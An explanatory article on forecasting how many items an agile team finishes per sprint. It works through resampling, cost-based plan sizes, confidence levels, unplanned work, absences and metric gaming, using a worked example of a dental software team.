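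For comparison, a constant forecast of eight items would have been within 25% of the dental team's actual count in six of its ten sprints. The comparison is loose because Helwerda's models could use details such as team size and the number of points planned for the sprint. If teams usually finish most of what they plan, the plan alone makes the result much easier to predict.

A second model, a neural network, predicted whether a sprint would end with unfinished stories. It achieved an F1 score of 90%, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of sprints with unfinished stories that it found. The baseline assumed that a team with unfinished stories in one sprint would have them in the next, and was right 73% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the improvement may not be exactly 17 points. The baseline also shows how often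 a model can be right just by repeating the last result.

Helwerda also used Monte Carlo simulation to predict the size of 35 backlogs, with 10,000 runs weighted towards recent sprints. Each simulation used the first third or the first two thirds of a project to predict the sprints that followed. The table shows the average error in story points, with its standard deviation across projects. A negative number means the predicted backlog was too small.

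| Simulation | From the first third | From the first two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work only | −65 ± 176 | −109 ± 258 |
| Finished work and changes to the backlog | 3 ± 172 | −23 ± 211 |

Including new and removed stories eliminated most of the bias, as the Hitachi team found on a small scale. But the spread in the first column hardly changed, so the average error was three points only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Using more history didn't help, and the simulations still underestimated the backlog when many new stories arrived suddenly.

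Forecasts improve when they can use information from the work in progress. In *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects using Delay Patterns*, Kula, Greuter and colleagues (2023) studied 4,040 large pieces of work, known as epics, from 270 teams at the bank ING. Their model updated its prediction of the overall delay at ten milestones, and its mean absolute error, relative to the length of the epic, fell from 0.19 to 0.04. These epics usually took three to twelve months, so we can infer little about a two-week sprint from this result, except that a forecast made halfway through should be better than one made on the first day.

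None of these studies tests the forecast the dental team needs, and published tests of one-sprint item-count forecasts are hard to find. Such a test would forecast each sprint's count for many teams, using earlier counts alone, and report calibration and scores next to those of a simple baseline. The data probably already exist. Helwerda's database contains 31,488 stories, or about ten per sprint. Near that size, whole-number effects and bad luck make a single team's record hard to interpret.

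## How many items should a team plan for a sprint?

The number of items a team should plan depends on the forecast distribution, which gives the chance of finishing each number of items, and on how bad it is to plan too many or too few. If leaving a planned item unfinished is four times as bad for the dental team as having to pull in an unplanned one, it should plan five or six items. The team then has to choose those items, allow for bugs and absences, and update the forecast during the sprint.

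### Choosing a plan from the costs

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole distribution as the forecast. Choosing a single number from that distribution is a decision that should depend on the consequences of being wrong.

If the dental team plans too many items, the clinics may arrange training for a feature that isn't ready. If it plans too few, it has to stop mid-sprint to discuss and choose another item. Suppose the team assigns a penalty of 4 to each planned item left unfinished and 1 to each item added mid-sprint.

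The team can decide one item at a time whether to enlarge a plan of q items. Let F(q) be the chance that it finishes q items or fewer. If that happens, an extra planned item stays unfinished and costs 4. Otherwise, planning the item saves the 1 unit it would have cost to pull it in later. The extra item is worth planning as long as

4 × F(q) < 1 − F(q), or F(q) < 1/(1 + 4) = 20%

The best plan is therefore the smallest number of items, q, for which the chance of finishing q or fewer, F(q), is at least 20%. The dental team finished four items or fewer in 10% of its sprints and five or fewer in 20%, so the plan based on its sprint counts is five. Resampling weeks instead gives a 17% chance of finishing five or fewer and a 28% chance of finishing six or fewer, so the plan is six.

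| Items planned | Average cost, sprint counts | Average cost, weeks resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 4.50 | 4.70 |

The two methods give nearly the same answer. On the sprint counts, planning five items and planning six result in the same loss, because the cumulative probability for five is exactly 20%, and the rule gives the smaller number. Planning eight items, the team's rounded average, results in a loss about 50% higher than that of the best plan.

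Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* gives the same rule for ordering stock in whole units. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) covers the general case. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, but faster in one direction, the best single number is a quantile of the distribution. If it grows equally fast in both, the best number is the median.

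The ratio of four to one is an assumption. O'Reilly's *Teams That Finish Early Accelerate Faster* argues that teams often take on too much and that missing the Sprint Goal prevents them from improving. This is a reason to think overplanning does more harm than underplanning, but it doesn't show how much more. A rough ratio is enough to choose a plan. On the sprint counts, no plan beats five items for any ratio from 4 to 9, and on the resampled weeks, six is best from about 2.6 to 4.8. If a team keeps the next few backlog items ready, it can pull one in more easily, which raises the ratio and favours a smaller plan.

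### Why 85% is only a convention

Every probability level implies a cost ratio. If an unfinished item costs r times as much as pulling one in, the team should plan the largest count that it has at least an r/(1 + r) chance of reaching. The dental team gets the same plans from its sprint counts and its resampled weeks:

| Probability level | Implied cost ratio | Dental team's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 items |
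| 70% | 2.3 | 7 items |
| 80% | 4 | 6 items |
| 85% | 5.7 | 5 items |
| 95% | 19 | 4 items |

The 85% level is a convention, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. Brown, in *The forecast was right. The conversation was wrong*, calls it the conservative standard that most practitioners settle on, while Kanban Guides use it only as an example. Vacanti (2025), in *Actionable Agile Metrics For Predictability*, says there is no fixed rule, although most teams he has seen start at 85%. He recommends choosing the level with customers. One of his clients finished 70% of its items within 25 days but needed 54 days to reach 85%, and its customer chose the 70% level.

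Cohn comes closest to the four-to-one ratio. In Mountain Goat Software's *An Agile Team Shouldn't Finish Everything Every Iteration*, he suggests that a team should finish everything it planned in about 80% of sprints, or fewer if people often interrupt it. He bases this on what a business needs and what a team can achieve, without calculating costs.

A team that plans at 50% treats planning too many items and planning too few as equally bad. The dental team would plan eight items and fall short in about four sprints out of ten, which may be acceptable if nobody outside the team relies on the plan. At 95%, it would plan four items and finish three or four more than planned in an average sprint. Ten sprints of data are also too few to support a 95% forecast without assumptions about how the number of finished items is distributed.

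Nave's *Flow Metrics & Analytics* recommends a confidence level of about 70% for easy work and 95% or 98% for unfamiliar work. But past counts of familiar work can't show how much longer unfamiliar work will take, so a higher level is a poor substitute for better data. Nave also suggests checking whether the past data already reflect an expected slowdown, which is more useful. Brown warns against moving to 95% after a missed forecast, because that only makes the forecast more cautious. He would keep the level and make the team's work steadier.

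### Turning the count into a plan

When others need a guarantee, Cohn's *The Goal of Sprint Planning* suggests that a team either plan only what it is very confident of finishing or commit to some items and list others as stretch goals. The forecast distribution helps the team decide how many items to put in each group.

Suppose the goal of sprint 11 is to let patients cancel appointments online, which requires four stories. The dental team puts these first, adds two other items to make a plan of six, and lists two more as optional. By resampling past weeks, the team estimates a 96% chance of finishing at least four items, 83% for six and 57% for eight. The clinics can rely on the goal, and the team can postpone the optional items without renegotiating.

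If meeting the goal would take eight stories, the product owner should reduce the goal before the sprint starts. A common rule of thumb is that at most 60% of the selected items should be essential. For a list of eight, that allows four essential items, which fits the dental team's forecast well. A team whose counts vary more from sprint to sprint would need a lower share.

### Deducting unplanned work only once

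The dental team counts bug fixes, so some of the items it expects to finish may be bugs that nobody has reported yet. To count these separately, it can mark each item that arrives after the sprint starts, as ACCU's *Unplanned work after the sprint starts?* suggests doing with yellow cards. Suppose its records show the following:

| Sprint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
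| All finished items | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Unplanned items | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Planned items | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The simplest method is to forecast from the bottom row. The team finished at least four planned items in nine of ten sprints and at least five in only eight of them, so its 85% forecast is four planned items. If it instead subtracts two unplanned items from its total forecast of five, it gets three. This is slightly too cautious, because a low total and many unplanned items don't always occur in the same sprint.

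Forecasting four items from the bottom row and then subtracting two for bugs is a serious mistake. The time the team spent on bugs has already lowered the planned counts, so a plan of two items would deduct that time twice.

Scrum Inc.'s *Interrupt Buffer* says that a team with a velocity of 200 points and 50 points of interruptions should plan only 150 points. This is correct if the 200 points include the interruptions, but if they cover only planned work, the team should plan all 200. In a comment on *Bye Bye Velocity. Hello Throughput*, Carignan (2019) says that throughput implicitly takes unplanned work into account. This is true only of total throughput, which counts both planned and unplanned work.

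A team can also reserve time for urgent interruptions. In an example from Innolution's *Can a Scrum Team Handle Both Plan-Driven and Interrupt-Driven Work?*, a reserve of 30 hours covers them in half of all sprints, and 45 hours covers them in 85%. A team that reserves 45 hours will usually have time left for its optional items. Innolution would use the reserve only for work that can't wait until the next sprint. If past interruptions vary too much for the team to choose a useful reserve, Innolution recommends considering a separate team to handle them.

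### Allowing for holidays and absences

Carignan's *Throughput-Driven Sprint Planning* lowers the forecast in proportion to absences. If a team of six finishes five items a week and two people are away, the forecast drops to three or four. Simulating the sprint with fewer sampled working days instead gives the range of outcomes as well as the average.

The dental team normally has 60 person-days in a sprint, with six people working ten days each. If two people are away for one week, 50 person-days remain, the same as about 8.3 days with the full team. The team can therefore draw eight daily counts instead of ten. Suppose that in its last 100 working days it finished no items on 37 days, one item on 51 and two items on 12.

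| Working days drawn | At least 4 items | At least 5 | At least 6 | Plan at a cost ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 93% | 83% | 6 |
| 9 | 96% | 88% | 73% | 5 |
| 8 | 92% | 79% | 60% | 4 |

A public holiday therefore reduces the plan by one item, and losing two people for a week reduces it by two. The real loss would be larger if one of them were the only tester.

A team can also deduct absences twice. If somebody was usually away for a day or two in past sprints, the daily counts already reflect that, so the team should deduct only absences beyond its usual level.

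### Updating the forecast during the sprint

Suppose the dental team planned six items for sprint 11, finished two in the first week and a third on the second Monday, and has four working days left.

Drawing four days from all 100 gives an 88% chance of finishing at least two more items and a 64% chance of finishing at least three more. With three items already finished, the 85% forecast for the whole sprint is 3 + 2 = 5 items, so the plan of six looks doubtful.

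But this team finishes more items in the second week of a sprint. Suppose it finished no items on 11 of its 50 second-week days, one item on 31 and two on eight. Drawing only from those days gives an 85% chance of finishing at least three more items, so the plan of six is still realistic.

If someone doesn't like a forecast, 55 Degrees suggests asking what the team will do differently this time. With four days left, the team could drop an optional item or have two people work together on a story required for the goal. Brown recommends agreeing in advance how much the forecast must change before the team reopens the plan, because small changes may be noise. The dental team might decide to talk to the clinics if its chance of meeting the goal falls below 70%.

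### What the age of unfinished items adds

Resampling does not account for the state of the items on the board. Three items waiting for a final check are much more likely to be finished by Friday than three that developers have just started. For this reason, Yeret Agility's *Flow Metrics for Scrum* recommends using throughput to plan the sprint and using work in progress and item age in the daily meeting.

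*The Kanban Pocket Guide* shows how an item's risk of finishing late grows as it ages. If a team expects to finish 85% of its items within a certain time, a new item has a 15% chance of taking longer. If the item is still unfinished at the age by which half of past items were done, the chance is 15/50, or 30%. At the age by which 70% were done, it is 15/30, or 50%. The guide suggests using these ages as prompts to help with the item, split it or remove whatever is blocking it.

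An old item can still be more likely than a new one to finish soon. In an example from Vacanti's book, a process finishes 50% of its items within seven days, 85% within 16 and 95% within 23. A new item has a 50% chance of finishing in the next seven days. An item that is already 16 days old has a 67% chance, because 15% of all items take longer than 16 days, and two-thirds of those finish by day 23.

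An item's stage in the workflow matters too. Yeret Agility gives the example of an item that is ten days old in a process that usually takes up to 16 days. There is probably no problem if the item is near the end of the workflow, but if it is still near the start, the team should find out why.

### Any six items or these six

The dental team's 83% chance of finishing at least six items applies to any six items. Suppose one of its six planned items, text-message reminders, is waiting for a phone company's approval, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time. The team can work on something else while it waits, so its chance of finishing six items hardly changes. But its chance of finishing all six planned items is at most 50%. If the approval is unrelated to the team's pace, that chance is about 0.83 × 0.5, or 41%, and an urgent bug could lower it further.

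Even when no item is blocked, the chance of finishing every item in a set can be much lower than the chance of finishing any one of them. If each of six items independently has a 95% chance of being done by the end of the sprint, the team has a 74% chance of finishing all six.

This is especially important for the sprint goal. If the goal required four stories and the reminders were one of them, it would have at most a 50% chance of being met, even though the team has a 96% chance of finishing at least four items. The team could get the approval before the sprint starts or choose a goal that doesn't depend on it. Kanban Guides describe a separate forecast of how long a single item should take, based on past cycle times. If the clinics are waiting for one feature, this is a better starting point than a forecast of how many items the team will finish in the sprint.

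### When the count becomes a target

A forecast count is useful only while the team has no reason to manipulate it. In *Bye Bye Velocity. Hello Throughput*, a reader points out that splitting a 13-point story into 13 one-point stories raises throughput from one to 13 and leaves velocity unchanged. If the dental team split every card in two to meet a target, its counts would average about 15 for the same amount of work. Once the team's history contained only these new counts, a product owner who still planned in cards of the original size would select about twice as many as the team could finish.

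A team can also raise its count by doing easy work first. Cohn explains in *Why Agile Teams Put So Much Emphasis on Being Done Each Iteration* that teams prefer small items when they get no credit for partly finished work. He considers this a benefit, and it usually is if teams split large items sensibly, but it causes trouble if they postpone the large items instead.

Suppose the team with 18 days of effort per sprint has 40 one-day items and ten five-day items on its backlog. If it mixes them evenly, it finishes ten items in each of five sprints. If it does all the small ones first, it finishes 18, 18, 6, 4 and 4. A forecast based on the first two sprints would then be 18 items for the third, but the team would finish only six.

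Comparing teams by how many items they finish gives them an incentive to change their counting rules. The dental team's board in sprint 10 had eight finished items under one set of rules and ten under another, so a manager who ranked teams by count would put a team using the second set 25% ahead for identical work. If the dental team adopted the looser rules to catch up, its history would mix two units. The comparison would also give the team less reason to help another team, because that work wouldn't add to its own count.

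A target for finishing the whole plan can have the opposite effect. Mountain Goat Software describes a chief executive who threatened to punish a team, possibly by dismissal, if it ever failed to finish everything. A team under that threat will plan cautiously, and if it also stops work when the plan is done, its history will understate how much it can finish. If the dental team had planned five items every sprint and stopped there, its record would contain nine sprints of five items and one of four. Its forecast chance of finishing eight or more would be zero instead of 60%, and one more sprint of four would lower its 85% forecast to four.

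Practitioners often suggest using several measures together. *Velocity alone doesn't measure success* (2020) describes a human resources team whose throughput was steady and looked healthy. The team worked in two-week sprints, but 85% of its items took up to 35 days each because it had started too many at once. Measuring cycle time exposed this problem, but it wouldn't expose excessive splitting, which raises throughput but also shortens cycle times. To detect splitting, the team would have to record how many finished pieces came from each original card.

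Cohn's goal of finishing the plan in 80% of sprints makes occasional misses acceptable, which removes some of the pressure to plan too little. A team could still exceed 80% by choosing very small plans. But a team with an 80% chance of finishing each plan would finish 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so a perfect record over 20 sprints suggests that the team is planning too little.
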